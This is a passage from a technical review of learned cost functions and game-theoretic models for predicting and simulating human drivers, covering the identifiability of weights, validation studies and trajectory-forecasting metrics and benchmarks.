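The independent version is also a fairly weak baseline. It predicts that the other cars will drive towards their destinations as if nobody else were there. If a queue is slowing down, the third driver in this model does not expect the second to brake for the first. Part of the game's advantage may therefore come from better forecasts of the neighbouring cars, which are possible without drivers anticipating reactions to their own moves. An independent model with a good car-following forecast would be a more informative baseline.

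The game also reduces the error only slightly, by about 4% from the independent version's 7.78 m. About 90% of the squared error lies along the path, so the model's mistakes are mostly in timing. Traffic lights explain some of this, because the recordings don't include their state.

For traffic simulation, Khakpour and colleagues recommend giving each vehicle the parameters fitted to a randomly chosen driver in its group. The vehicles' average speeds then varied 92% as much as in the recordings, compared with 81% when every vehicle had its group's average parameters.

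### Several equilibria and limited time

The merge has a second equilibrium at a = −4 and b = 4, where B goes first. The costs are the same and don't favour either solution. Khakpour and colleagues note that the equilibrium their solver reaches depends on the parameters and the starting point, a simulation in which every vehicle ignores the others. A simulator only needs a plausible outcome, but a predictor that gets the passing order wrong will be off by several car lengths.

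Fitting can also suffer if the recording shows B going first but the solver finds the equilibrium with A first. The algorithm may then change A's desired speed until the order flips, so the fitted speed would depend on which equilibrium the solver finds as well as on what the driver wants. A separate yield-or-pass decision, as in the hierarchical model, would avoid this by giving each passing order its own probability.

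Khakpour and colleagues checked their solutions by trying to improve each driver's plan while holding the other vehicles' controls fixed. Where the solver had converged, 93 to 94% of drivers could not reduce their cost by more than 1%, compared with 58 to 60% for plans from the independent version. The search started from the solution and two nearby variations, so it could easily miss a better plan with a different passing order.

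Computing time grows quickly with the number of vehicles. Solving the game took 0.4 seconds for one vehicle, 1.9 for two, 5.2 for three and 10.4 for four, on a single processor thread with unoptimised code. It typically took 2.1 seconds per case, compared with 1.4 for the independent and cooperative versions and 0.7 for SUMO. The game runs faster than real time for most of the simulated interactions, but an automated car that updates its predictions several times a second would need a much faster solver. Liu and colleagues' planner reached such speeds in a simpler setting, taking 35 milliseconds per step in a test with two small robots and a person, starting each time from the previous solution.

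### The objection that drivers do not solve games

A driver approaching a junction has a second or two to act, does not know the other drivers' costs and does not solve coupled equations. Khakpour and colleagues respond to this objection by describing the equilibrium as a computational device for resolving conflicts between vehicles, not a claim about how drivers think. Inverse optimal control makes the same kind of assumption about a single driver.

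The reply is sufficient for a simulator, which needs realistic traffic but not an explanation of how drivers think. It is less convincing as a defense of the same study's conclusion that its drivers are best described as anticipating each other while pursuing their own objectives. Simple habits, such as slowing down when a crossing car does not, could produce similar trajectories. Khakpour and colleagues also cite evidence that drivers sometimes respond simultaneously and sometimes one after the other, so a single type of game is unlikely to fit all interactions.

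Close encounters would best test the competing assumptions, because the predicted behaviour differs most there, but the Foggy Bottom recordings contain few. The predicted distance between crossing vehicles was typically 9 to 13 m, too far for the conflict term to have much effect.

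## Checking whether the recovered cost describes the driver

Minimising a learned cost function may produce trajectories close to those that people drive even if its features and weights do not describe what those people care about. Tests on held-out recordings directly check only how closely the trajectories match. That may be enough for forecasting ordinary traffic, but whether the function describes what drivers care about matters when someone uses it in situations that the recordings do not cover, such as near-collisions.

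Accurate prediction does not establish that the recovered cost describes the driver, because two cost functions can lead to exactly the same driving. Even when the driving differs, the difference may be small, because a change in one weight can almost cancel the effect of a change in another. If a feature stays near zero throughout the recordings, its weight can take almost any value without affecting the fit.

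### Different costs, same driving

Suppose every candidate trajectory covers the same stretch of straight road in the same time, and the cost penalises squared departures from a target speed v*. Over T time steps, the penalty is

Σ(vₜ − v*)² = Σvₜ² − 2v* Σvₜ + Tv*²

The distance covered is Σvₜ Δt, so Σvₜ is the same for every candidate. The last two terms are therefore constant, and the candidates rank in the same order whatever the target speed. Drivers with desired speeds of 8 m/s and 15 m/s behave identically, so no number of such recordings can distinguish them. This is why the desired speed had so little effect in the Washington study when the model was given the end point and arrival time.

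Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study the general problem for finite sets of states and actions. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the driver takes action a in state s. In one of their models of behaviour, this probability is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). Here Q is the reward for the action plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets how random the driver is. It follows from their definitions that, for a given λ and a driver who visits every state, a reward r fits the behaviour exactly when

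r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)]

for some function V of the state. Here γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. V can be any function, so a problem with 100 states leaves 100 numbers completely free, even for an observer who knows the driver's behaviour perfectly.

For example, if V is 10 in the left lane and 0 in the right lane, and γ = 0.9, the extra terms add 1 to the reward for each step the driver stays in the left lane, subtract 9 for moving into it and add 10 for moving out. These amounts cancel over time, so the driver's behaviour does not change. But the rewards with and without these terms predict different behaviour when circumstances change. If half of all attempts to move left now fail, the penalty for trying is still 9, but the expected later benefit falls from 9 to 4.5, so the modelled driver will try less often than one whose reward has V = 0.

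A cost with only a few features has much less of this freedom, because most functions V cannot be built from those features. However, this reduction in ambiguity comes from the researcher's assumption about which features matter. If that assumption is wrong, the data may determine the weights precisely and the recovered cost may still misdescribe the driver.

### Choosing one reward from many

Lazzati and Metelli propose a way to choose a reward when the observer has only the recorded behaviour. The set of rewards that fit the behaviour is unbounded, so it has no ordinary average. They prove that the common remedy of considering only rewards between −1 and 1 can favour some behaviours, because more of the rewards in that range lead to those behaviours. They instead limit the value of each state and the loss from choosing a worse action. Within these limits, every behaviour corresponds to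 an equal volume of rewards, provided no action is too improbable.

They then choose the centroid, or average, of the rewards that fit the recorded behaviour. For the model above, this is log π(a|s), up to scale and an added constant. It is the earlier formula with V set to zero. If a driver approaching a yellow light brakes 80% of the time, holds speed 15% of the time and accelerates 5% of the time, taking these logs gives rewards of −0.22, −1.90 and −3.00.

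A planner that maximises the centroid of the bounded set of rewards minimises its average loss over that set. If the model of behaviour is right, its plan is also optimal under the driver's true reward in the original environment. In a changed environment, the planner tends to repeat the recorded actions, as Lazzati and Metelli found in simulations on a ten-by-ten grid. This is a reasonable default, but braking has a high reward under the centroid only because the driver often braked, so the centroid does not show whether the driver was worried about a fine or a crash.

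### Varying one weight at a time

A researcher with a fitted model can check directly whether the recordings determine its weights. Khakpour and colleagues did this for 120 vehicles in their intersection data. They varied one parameter at a time over nine values across its allowed range, kept the others at their fitted values, and solved the game again for each value. They called a parameter unidentifiable for a vehicle if neither raising nor lowering it increased the position error by at least 5 cm or 5%, whichever was larger. The table covers seven of the ten parameters. The model was given the end point and arrival time, as in fitting.

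| Parameter | Vehicles tested | Not identifiable | Typical range of error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on keeping to the reference speed | 120 | 0% | 1.92 |
| Weight on acceleration | 120 | 6% | 0.88 |
| Weight on final position | 120 | 5% | 1.49 |
| Weight on the gap to the car ahead | 28 | 21% | 0.94 |
| Weight on sideways acceleration | 120 | 50% | 0.15 |
| Perception delay | 68 | 50% | 0.08 |
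| Weight on predicted conflicts | 55 | 71% | 0.00 |

The recordings contain information about speed tracking and acceleration but little about the conflict weight, since changing that weight from 10 to 1,000 typically made no measurable difference to the error. The bell-shaped conflict term falls from 61% of its maximum at a predicted separation of 3 m to about 1% at 9 m and less than 0.01% at 13 m. Predicted separations in the recordings were typically 9 to 13 m, so even a very large weight was multiplied by a value close to zero.

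This test can show that a parameter is undetermined, but passing it is weaker evidence that the parameter is determined, because the test holds the other parameters fixed. Both weights in the one-second example would pass, even though a single action determines only their ratio. Khakpour and colleagues avoid that particular problem by fixing the lane-keeping weight at 50. A stricter test would refit the other parameters at each trial value.

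The result also casts doubt on whether the recovered weights show that drivers take more care where there are no signals. For vehicles going straight ahead, the median conflict weight was 199 at the intersection without signals and 68 at those with them. Arbitrary values would also have medians in this region, because the search covered 10 to 1,000 on a logarithmic scale, whose midpoint is 100. The groups at the intersection without signals were also small, with 3 to 22 interacting vehicles each, and Khakpour and colleagues call the differences descriptive.

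Recordings do show the effects of interaction when drivers respond to one another often enough. Huang and colleagues found that removing the interaction terms from their models of individual highway drivers made the models less accurate. In the Washington data, removing the following, conflict and contact terms together raised the fitting error from 0.88 m to 1.03 m for vehicles with a partner. Much of this effect probably comes from following the car ahead, since the data determine the weight on the following term for most followers.

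### What the conflict weight does in close encounters

To see what effect the undetermined weights have, Khakpour and colleagues simulated much closer encounters than those in the recordings. They took 12 recorded pairs of vehicles on crossing or merging routes and shifted one vehicle in time so that both would reach the conflict point within two seconds of each other. This produced 93 scenarios. Both simulated drivers planned five seconds ahead and replanned every half second. Gaps and decelerations in the table are medians, and a negative gap means the vehicles overlapped.

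| Conflict weight | Collisions | Smallest gap (m) | Peak deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | −0.15 | 2.54 |
| 100 | 43% | 0.39 | 2.51 |
| 316 | 28% | 0.93 | 2.29 |
| 1,000 | 12% | 2.11 | 1.86 |
| 1,000, with a stiffer contact barrier and a steering weight of 100 | 0% | 2.18 | 1.69 |

Raising the conflict weight from 100 to 1,000 cut collisions from 43% to 12% and made braking gentler, because the drivers adjusted earlier. The remaining collisions occurred because the original penalty on contact is capped, and just before impact it was smaller than the penalty for braking. A rectangular barrier with a weight 100 times larger prevented every collision. Raising the steering weight along with the conflict weight, without the new barrier, left the collision rate at 12%.

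Costs that fit ordinary driving almost equally well can therefore differ more than threefold in how often they lead to a crash. We can't conclude from this that 1,000 is the true human value, because it is the top of the search range and nobody recorded people in these 93 artificial conflicts. People surely crash in far fewer than 43% of such encounters, but the model's higher crash rate could come from the form of the conflict term as well as its weight.

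Khakpour and colleagues recommend estimating the parameters that the trajectories determine and setting the conflict and steering weights from safety and comfort targets. The cross-validated position error also fell slightly, from 7.45 m to 7.29 m, when both weights were set this way. This is a sensible way to build a simulator, but the designer chooses the conflict weight, so it doesn't measure drivers' caution.

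The steering weight, which penalises sideways acceleration, is easier to check against human behaviour. It hardly affects a vehicle's position, because the lane fixes the path, but it strongly affects how sharply the vehicle turns. Raising it from 0.1 to 100 lowered the median peak sideways acceleration from 4.05 to 1.89 m/s², compared with 1.59 m/s² in the recorded turns. So even when positions don't determine a weight, its effect can show up in another quantity from the same recordings. To check the conflict weight, researchers would need recordings of closer encounters.

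### Reading a table of learned weights

The weights that Wu and colleagues report are a good exercise in interpretation.

| Feature | Free driving | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal acceleration | 1 | 1 |
| Jerk | 0.363 | 0.007 |
| Lateral acceleration | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Difference from the speed limit | 0.14 | 0.102 |
| Future distance | – | 0.007 |
| Future interaction distance | – | 0.022 |

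Wu and colleagues conclude that people care more about longitudinal acceleration in both settings. They add that drivers who interact pay more attention to the future interaction distance and less to jerk and lateral acceleration.

The table does show how the model ranks trajectories. In free driving, raising the normalised longitudinal acceleration feature by 0.1 adds as much cost as raising the normalised jerk feature by about 0.28. Anyone can test this trade-off against the trajectories people choose.

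The weight of 0.007 on future distance describes only preferences among paths that the motion planner classified as safe, because the planner had already discarded the colliding candidates. It doesn't show that merging drivers hardly mind a collision, since a driver who would never risk one could have the same weight.

A close match to the recorded lateral acceleration does not confirm its weight in the cost function. Lateral acceleration overlaps with speed, so the model can match it even when that weight is near zero. In free driving, the model reproduced the recorded lateral acceleration and speed features with a relative deviation of 0.09 each.

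Comparing the two columns is harder still, and not only because the roundabouts and scaling differ. The weight on longitudinal acceleration is fixed at 1, so a stronger dislike of acceleration makes all the other weights look smaller. If merging drivers cared just as much about speed but 1.4 times as much about acceleration, the weight on speed would fall from 0.14 to 0.10, roughly as in the table.

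A stronger claim about preferences would require the weights to stay similar when refitted to different samples of drivers, different candidate sets and slightly different feature lists. Wu and colleagues note that their reward is an average over the drivers, so it may not describe any one of them.

### A validation on German motorways

Another check is to let a simulated driver minimise the learned cost and see whether it performs the same manoeuvres as the human. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021) did this in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* for a model that Sadigh and colleagues had used in a controller for automated cars. The model's four features are the squared difference from a desired speed and bell curves for the lane centres, the road edges and other vehicles. The desired speed is the highest speed in the human driver's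 recording.

They extracted all 5,581 single lane changes to the left from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways, and fitted separate weights to each one with Levine and Koltun's likelihood. They then placed a simulated driver with these weights in the same scene and gave it perfect knowledge of where the surrounding vehicles would go, so the test was about as favourable to the model as possible.

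Fitting failed for 2,302 of the lane changes, or 41%. The other 3,279 simulated drivers behaved as follows.

| Outcome | Simulated drivers | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lane | 40.2% | 100% |
| Collided | 26.7% | 0% |
| Stayed behind another vehicle | 18.1% | 0% |
| Left the road | 15.0% | 0% |

Even the simulated drivers that did change lane left smaller safety margins than the human drivers. As they crossed the lane marking, they were on average 0.85 seconds behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 1.05 seconds for the humans. They were also closing in faster, with an average inverse time to collision of 0.47 per second (about 2 seconds until impact), compared with 0.19 per second (about 5 seconds) for the humans.

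Siebinga and colleagues traced many of the collisions to the way the collision weight is learned. A driver who moves left near another car enters the area where the collision feature is large. The shape of this area is fixed, so the algorithm can fit this move only by giving the feature a low weight. In simulation, the modelled driver then has no reason to enter that area and stays in the right lane, where the weight is too low to keep it from hitting the slower vehicle ahead. They expect that a weight chosen by hand would mainly have mistimed the lane change, so learning the weight can do more harm than choosing it. They suggest replacing the distance-based feature with one based on time to collision.

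In nearly all of the failed fits, the optimiser tried a negative weight on departures from the desired speed, which rewarded them and made the likelihood impossible to compute. This may be partly a numerical problem. In a model with only the speed term, the best weight for a driver who stays 5 m/s below the desired speed is 1/(2 × 5²), or 0.02. This is positive but so close to zero that an optimiser starting from a much higher value can easily overshoot into negative weights. Siebinga and colleagues note that restricting the sign of the weight might have prevented the failures.

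The short planning horizon is another weakness. The simulated driver looks ahead five frames, or 0.2 seconds, partly to keep the fitting tractable. At the highest sideways acceleration the simulation allows, 1.63 m/s², a car starting from straight travel moves only about 3 cm sideways in that time. Such a driver cannot foresee the benefit of overtaking and notices a collision only when it is almost too late to brake. Siebinga and colleagues mainly blame the features and leave longer horizons to future work, but their experiment does not separate the effect of the features from that of the horizon.

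The results are strong evidence against this cost with this horizon. They are weaker evidence about models that plan several seconds ahead, and Siebinga and colleagues argue that a model with different features needs its own validation. The intersection game did better on a small check of this kind. When Khakpour and colleagues gave it the end points, it reproduced the passing order in seven of eight held-out pairs where one driver waited for a gap.

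The study also shows that position error alone is a poor measure of a model's realism, because a predicted path that collides with a car in the next lane may lie only a short distance from the path the human took. Siebinga and colleagues therefore recommend checking first which manoeuvre the model performs, and only then comparing its timing and safety margins with those of human drivers.

### Differences between drivers

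A single cost can also misdescribe drivers because their weights differ. Averaging the weights does not solve this, since behaviour is not linear in them. In the one-second example, with w₁ = 1, a driver with w₂ = 1 accelerates at 2.5 m/s² and one with w₂ = 9 at 0.5 m/s². Their average acceleration is 1.5 m/s², but a driver with the average weight, w₂ = 5, accelerates at only 0.83 m/s².

Khakpour and colleagues saw this effect in their held-out data. When end points were unknown, vehicles given their group's average parameters travelled at 3.72 m/s on average, compared with 3.20 m/s in the recordings. Vehicles given the parameters of randomly chosen drivers averaged 3.00 m/s. The researchers recommend the group average for predicting a particular vehicle, but the evidence is mixed. Randomly chosen drivers' parameters gave a larger position error than the group average when the end point and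 time were known (2.68 m against 2.47 m) but a smaller one when they were not (7.04 m against 7.43 m). Neither difference in error was statistically significant.

The same person can also drive differently each time they face the same situation. Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, recorded one driver following a car in a simulator through nine scenarios, 30 times each. They fitted a separate cost function to each three-second stretch, then fitted a probability distribution to the resulting weights. In tests, cost functions with weights drawn from this distribution gave a speed RMSE of 1.43 m/s, compared with 1.88 m/s for a single cost function.

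The improvement does not show that the driver's preferences kept changing. When a driver accelerates differently on two days, a model with a distribution of costs represents the difference as a change of preference and the maximum-entropy model represents it as noise around one preference, but both can reproduce the same spread of behaviour. The evidence for changing preferences would be stronger if weights estimated from one part of a drive predicted the driver's behaviour in the next part better than the average weights did.

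The same doubt applies to the perception delay in the intersection study. Giving each driver a delay reduced the fitting error from 0.93 m to 0.88 m for interacting vehicles, but it did not significantly improve predictions for new drivers, who were given their group's average delay. Khakpour and colleagues attribute this to delay being a personal trait that a group average does not capture. Overfitting is another possible explanation, because the data did not determine the delay for half of the vehicles tested.

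### Limited attention

Inverse optimal control usually assumes that drivers take everything in the model into account, so a driver who passes close to a parked car without noticing it will appear not to mind being close. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans well but considers only some of the objects in the scene. The driver tends to choose a set that is not too large but still leads to a good plan, and may also be biased towards or against certain kinds of object. The method estimates these biases from behaviour, assuming the reward is known.

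One study simulated a driver with a tendency to ignore ice in a small grid world and fitted an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning model to 100 of its trajectories. The model was given the true reward and could add a bonus for driving on ice, but it did not reproduce the behaviour. The simulated driver had crossed two ice patches between traffic cones about equally often, whereas the fitted model crossed the first and largely avoided the second. The fitted model was also more erratic and sometimes failed to reach the goal. No adjustment of the reward terms the study allowed could reproduce the effect of not noticing the ice.

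Attention biases can also be hard to identify. In tests with 1,000 simulated drivers, Banerjee and colleagues recovered the biases about ice and cones well, but the bias about parked cars less well. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers will nearly always attend to parked cars, whatever their bias. They also recovered biases related to other vehicles' motion in ten traffic scenes from the Waymo data, using 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver. They have not yet tested the method on human drivers or estimated rewards and attention together. Joint estimation would be harder because a low weight and a lack of attention can produce similar driving.

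### Short planning horizons and irrational choices

A driver's limited planning horizon can also be mistaken for a preference. A driver who brakes late behind a slowing car may be looking only two seconds ahead, or may not mind braking hard. Ozkan and Ma (2022), in *Inverse Resource Rational Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Model*, try to learn the horizon together with the cost. For each 12-second stretch of simulator driving by one person, they fit weights with horizons of two, three and four seconds and keep the horizon whose predicted features are closest to the recorded ones.

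The preferred horizon varied between driving scenarios, which Ozkan and Ma interpret as evidence that the driver's mental resources changed over time. However, in their example stretch, all three horizons gave speeds close to the recorded ones once the weights had adjusted, so the data may be weak evidence of which horizon the driver used. The speed RMSE in testing was 1.28 m/s, but they report no fixed-horizon model for comparison, so the benefit of learning the horizon is unclear.

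Some driving looks irrational under any plausible cost. Hu, Sun and Tomizuka (2019), in *Generic Prediction Architecture Considering both Rational and Irrational Driving Behaviors*, combine a neural network that generates possible trajectories with a cost learned by inverse reinforcement learning. They add copies of the lowest-cost trajectory to the network's samples, then use the cost to make the safer samples more probable. They keep the dangerous samples to warn the automated car of possible collisions. In one roundabout scene, 70% of the network's samples ended in a collision, compared with 30% for the combined method.

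The 30% figure depends on how many low-cost trajectories the method adds, which the team set by hand for the demonstration, so it does not estimate how often people would crash there. Some of the collisions may also be the network's mistakes. In two artificial scenes, the team judged its predicted collisions to be failures because either driver could have prevented them by braking in time. A high cost under the learned function is therefore not enough to identify irrational driving. The trajectory may be one that no human would drive, or the driver may have a good reason for it that the cost function does not include.

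## How accurate the predictions are

Most studies of learned costs report prediction error as their main result. Published errors range from a few tenths of a metre to more than eleven metres. Much of that range comes from how researchers measure the error and how much information about the future they give the model.

### Distance errors

Most accuracy measures use the distance between the predicted and the recorded position at the same moment. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean of these distances over the prediction horizon, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of the horizon. If a forecast is off by 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m after one, two, three and four seconds, its ADE is 1.9 m and its FDE is 4 m.

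Xu and colleagues use the root-mean-square error (RMSE) at a fixed time t:

RMSE(t) = √( (1/N) Σ ‖ŷᵢₜ − yᵢₜ‖² )

Here ŷᵢₜ is the predicted position of vehicle i at time t, yᵢₜ is its position in the data, and N is the number of test trajectories. Squaring the errors gives large ones more influence. If two vehicles have errors of 1 m and 7 m, the mean error is 4 m but the RMSE is 5 m.

Khakpour and colleagues instead compute the root mean square error over each vehicle's whole window, then average over the vehicles. By this measure, their game's predictions for the held-out vehicles in Washington have an error of 7.42 m, over windows averaging 8.4 seconds. The same predictions have an ADE of 0.91 m over the first three seconds and an FDE of 8.41 m at six seconds, so an error figure is hard to interpret without its definition and horizon.

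### The best of several guesses

Forecasting networks usually output several trajectories, each with a confidence. *PanguMotion* (2026) and *HiMAP* (2026) both define the standard scores, minADE and minFDE, which are the average and final errors of the predicted trajectory closest to the recorded one. A subscript gives the number of predicted trajectories, so minFDE₆ is the smallest final error among six. The miss rate is the share of cases in which the final error exceeds 2 m.

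These scores can make a forecast look much better than it is. Suppose one forecaster can narrow a car's future position down to a 10 m stretch of its lane, with every position in it equally likely, while a less capable forecaster can narrow it down only to a 30 m stretch. Each spreads its guesses evenly over its stretch.

| What the forecaster knows | Average error, one guess | Average error, best of six |
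|---|---|---|
| Position within 10 m | 2.5 m | 0.42 m |
| Position within 30 m | 7.5 m | 1.25 m |

Scoring only the closest of six guesses cuts the measured error to a sixth, even though the forecaster's model of the driver is no better. The less capable forecaster with six guesses also appears twice as accurate as the better one with a single guess. An automated car benefits less from the extra guesses than the score suggests, because it has no way to identify the closest one in advance.

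The Brier-minFDE partly corrects for this by adding (1 − p)² to the minFDE, where p is the probability the model assigns to the closest trajectory. With equal probabilities of 1/6, the penalty is 0.69, which raises the better forecaster's score from 0.42 to 1.11. The penalty is at most 1, so assigning almost no probability to the closest trajectory adds no more to the score than one extra metre of error.

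On real data, the number of guesses also has a large effect on the error. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) reports results on Argoverse 2, a benchmark of about 250,000 city scenes with a six-second prediction horizon. Its average displacement error is 1.32 for the best of six guesses and 2.19 for a single guess, both including a confidence penalty.

A network's confidence in each predicted trajectory is hard to learn because each scene has only one recorded future. A driver who yielded might just as plausibly have gone first, but the data do not show it. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mode-as-Sequence* that networks are commonly trained by correcting only the guess closest to the recording. The other guesses receive little training signal, so the network often produces near-duplicates with almost equal confidences.

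### Likelihood

Likelihood scores the whole predicted distribution by the probability density it assigns to what the driver did. Suppose three models each predict a position that is 2 m off, using bell curves with standard deviations of 1, 2 and 4 m. Their negative log-likelihoods are 2.92, 2.11 and 2.43, where lower is better. The second model scores best because its standard deviation equals its error, while the first model's distribution is too narrow and the third's is too wide.

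Likelihood suits maximum-entropy models because they are trained to maximise it, but values from different methods are rarely comparable. For example, a model that gives every candidate trajectory equal probability assigns the recorded one 0.1 if there are ten candidates and 0.01 if there are 100. Methods that use Langevin sampling do not compute the exact likelihood, and Xu and colleagues report only distances.

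### Highway results from 2019

Xu and colleagues compared their learned linear cost with three other methods. The first keeps the car's speed constant and its steering at zero. The second is Levine and Koltun's Laplace method. The third, *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), trains a driving policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its driving from the recorded driving. The table gives the RMSE in metres.

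| Method | NGSIM, 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | Massachusetts, 1 s | 2 s | 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.569 | 1.623 | 3.075 | 4.919 | 0.340 | 0.544 | 1.023 |
| Laplace method | 0.503 | 1.468 | 2.801 | 4.530 | 0.386 | 0.617 | 0.987 |
| GAIL | 0.367 | 0.738 | 1.275 | 2.360 | 0.368 | 0.626 | 0.977 |
| Learned cost, iLQR | 0.351 | 0.603 | 0.969 | 1.874 | 0.307 | 0.491 | 0.786 |
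| Learned cost, gradient descent | 0.318 | 0.644 | 1.149 | 2.138 | 0.257 | 0.413 | 0.660 |
| Learned cost, Langevin (average) | 0.311 | 0.575 | 0.880 | 1.860 | 0.255 | 0.401 | 0.637 |
| Learned cost, Langevin (best sample) | 0.203 | 0.458 | 0.801 | 1.690 | 0.157 | 0.354 | 0.607 |

On NGSIM, Langevin sampling's four-second error was 62% lower than constant velocity's and 21% lower than GAIL's. It was only 1.4 cm lower than iLQR's, so the choice between sampling and optimisation hardly mattered there. The choice mattered more on the Massachusetts data, where iLQR was also less accurate than plain gradient descent. Xu and colleagues attribute the two optimisers' different results to the roads, because the Massachusetts highway has sharper curves and NGSIM has stronger accelerations.

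On NGSIM, the Laplace method predicted little better than constant velocity despite having the same ten features and iLQR solver, so its learned weights were probably at fault. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the Laplace approximation, but many of their features are plain distances, which are poorly suited to it.

On the Massachusetts highway, assuming constant velocity gave more accurate predictions than both GAIL and the Laplace method at one and two seconds, and at three seconds its error was less than 5 cm larger than theirs. This simple rule is hard to beat over short horizons because highway drivers mostly hold their speed. However, it also assumes the car travels straight. At 30 m/s, a bend with a radius of 4 km shifts the lane about 1 m sideways from a straight line in three seconds, which is as large as the rule's entire error. A stronger baseline that held speed and followed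 the lane might have been nearly as accurate as the learned cost, but Xu and colleagues do not report one.

The last row gives the best of several samples, so it is not comparable with methods that make one prediction. Xu and colleagues do not state the number of samples. Choosing the best one reduced the NGSIM error at four seconds by only 9%, which suggests that the samples were closer to one another than to the recorded trajectory. If so, the predictions were overconfident and rarely included a distinct alternative, such as yielding instead of going first.

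### What the predictor knew

In these tests, the optimiser that used the learned cost was given the neighbouring cars' true future positions. If the car ahead was going to brake in three seconds, the optimiser could plan for it from the start. GAIL picks each action from the current situation, so it could respond only once the braking began. It also did not receive the hand-crafted features. GAIL's larger error therefore does not show that learning a cost is better than learning a policy.

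When Xu and colleagues predicted all the cars together, without using the neighbours' futures, the four-second error rose 22%, from 1.860 m to 2.262 m. Part of the increase may come from harder sampling, since the algorithm had to choose thousands of control values at once. Even so, this is the most direct estimate of how much using the neighbours' futures improved the predictions.

On NGSIM, the prediction error of Xu and colleagues' method more than doubled in the last second, from 0.88 m to 1.86 m. If the unexplained goal point in their cost had been the recorded position at four seconds and had a large weight, the error should have levelled off towards the end. The goal was therefore probably a rougher target, such as a point further along the lane, or it had little influence.

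The NGSIM errors are measured against fitted tracks, which differ from the recorded positions by 0.97 m. Measuring against the recorded positions instead would raise the errors most at short horizons. If the fitting error is independent of the prediction error and equally large at every moment, the learned cost's one-second error becomes √(0.311² + 0.97²), or 1.02 m instead of 0.31 m. The constant-velocity error rises from 0.57 m to 1.12 m, so the learned cost's advantage shrinks from 45% to 9%. At four seconds, the learned cost's error rises only from 1.86 m to 2.10 m. None of these figures is the error relative to the cars' true positions, because the recorded positions are noisy too.

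Khakpour and colleagues show how much knowledge of the future can matter. They tested their game on the same 96 vehicles with different amounts of information:

| What the game knew besides the route | Average position error |
|---|---|
| End point and arrival time | 2.47 m |
| End point only | 4.33 m |
| Neither | 7.42 m |

The error tripled when the model was not given the end point and arrival time. Without that information, replacing the game-theoretic model with maximum-entropy IRL raised the error by only 8%. A study that gives its model the goal can therefore report a much lower error than a study that doesn't, even if its model is worse.

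Supplying the end point can also hide differences between models. When Khakpour and colleagues gave all five models the end point, the models' errors ranged from 4.09 m to 4.41 m and did not differ significantly. The error of SUMO, the rule-based simulator, fell from 11.69 m to 4.10 m, and its median error was the lowest of the five.

Even the hardest of these tests is easier in one way than prediction on the road, because the models were given each vehicle's route. An automated car often has to predict whether the car ahead will turn. The test is also harder in one way, because the models were given only each vehicle's starting state, while a predictor on the road can use a few seconds of observation to detect that a driver is slow.

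### Forecasting networks in 2025 and 2026

The main public benchmarks withhold the true trajectories for their test scenes. According to Waymo's *Motion Prediction* page, a model receives a map and one second of history, and predicts the trajectories of up to eight road users over the next eight seconds. The rules on Waymo's *Interaction Prediction* page are similar, but the model must predict two interacting road users jointly. Argoverse 2 provides five seconds of history.

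Waymo's main scores include mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a model gives its accurate trajectories more confidence than its inaccurate ones. The table shows leading results reported by Zhou and colleagues and by *RetroMotion* (2025). All the final errors are for the best of six guesses.

| Benchmark | Method | mAP | Final error (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2, one road user | ModeSeq | – | 1.26 |
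| Waymo, separate predictions | MTR v3, several models combined | 0.486 | 1.11 |
| Waymo, separate predictions | ModeSeq, single model | 0.445 | 1.08 |
| Waymo, joint predictions | RetroMotion, combined with BeTopNet | 0.252 | 2.09 |
| Waymo, joint predictions | QCNeXt | 0.235 | 1.68 |

Which method ranks first depends on the measure. In the joint task, the RetroMotion combination has higher precision than QCNeXt, but QCNeXt's closest prediction is 0.41 m nearer to the recorded end point. Unlike ModeSeq, MTR v3 also uses laser data.

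Recent gains on these benchmarks are small. *IMR* (July 2026) improves on QCNeXt's Brier-minFDE by 0.06 in joint prediction on Argoverse 2. In the single-vehicle task, the model in *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling* (2026) ties with an earlier network, DeMo, for the best Brier-minFDE among the methods compared. A parallel version of ModeSeq won Waymo's 2025 interaction contest. Waymo announced no formal contests for 2026 on its *Challenges* page, but the leaderboards still accept entries.

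None of the methods in the table uses inverse optimal control. The clearest use of a learned cost on these benchmarks is the hybrid method in *Foresight in Motion* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025). One network divides the scene into grid cells, learns a reward for each cell with the maximum-entropy method, and then samples many plausible paths across the grid. A second network turns these paths into trajectories, groups similar ones together and refines them into a few final forecasts.

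Pei and colleagues report highly competitive accuracy on Argoverse and on nuScenes, another public driving data set, and say that the method makes the predicted confidences more reliable. They show that a learned reward can be useful inside a modern forecasting system. However, a network generates the final trajectories without minimising a cost over steering and acceleration, so nothing guarantees that a car could follow them. The reward is also a map of the scene, with no weights that describe a driver's preferences.

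### Which comparisons are fair

Xu and colleagues' 1.86 m and ModeSeq's 1.26 m are not directly comparable, so they do not show that networks have overtaken learned costs. ModeSeq has six guesses, though it also looks two seconds further ahead and does not know the neighbours' futures. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* reports a final error of 4.59 for a single guess on Argoverse 2, of which at most 1 can come from the confidence penalty. This higher figure does not show that learned costs are better either, because the cost-based method was tested on freeway rather than city traffic and had information that the networks lacked.

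Waymo's scores are even further removed. According to *RetroMotion*, its metrics average over horizons of three, five and eight seconds, and over vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. A final error of 1.08 m is therefore not the error for a car after eight seconds, and slow-moving pedestrians probably lower it.

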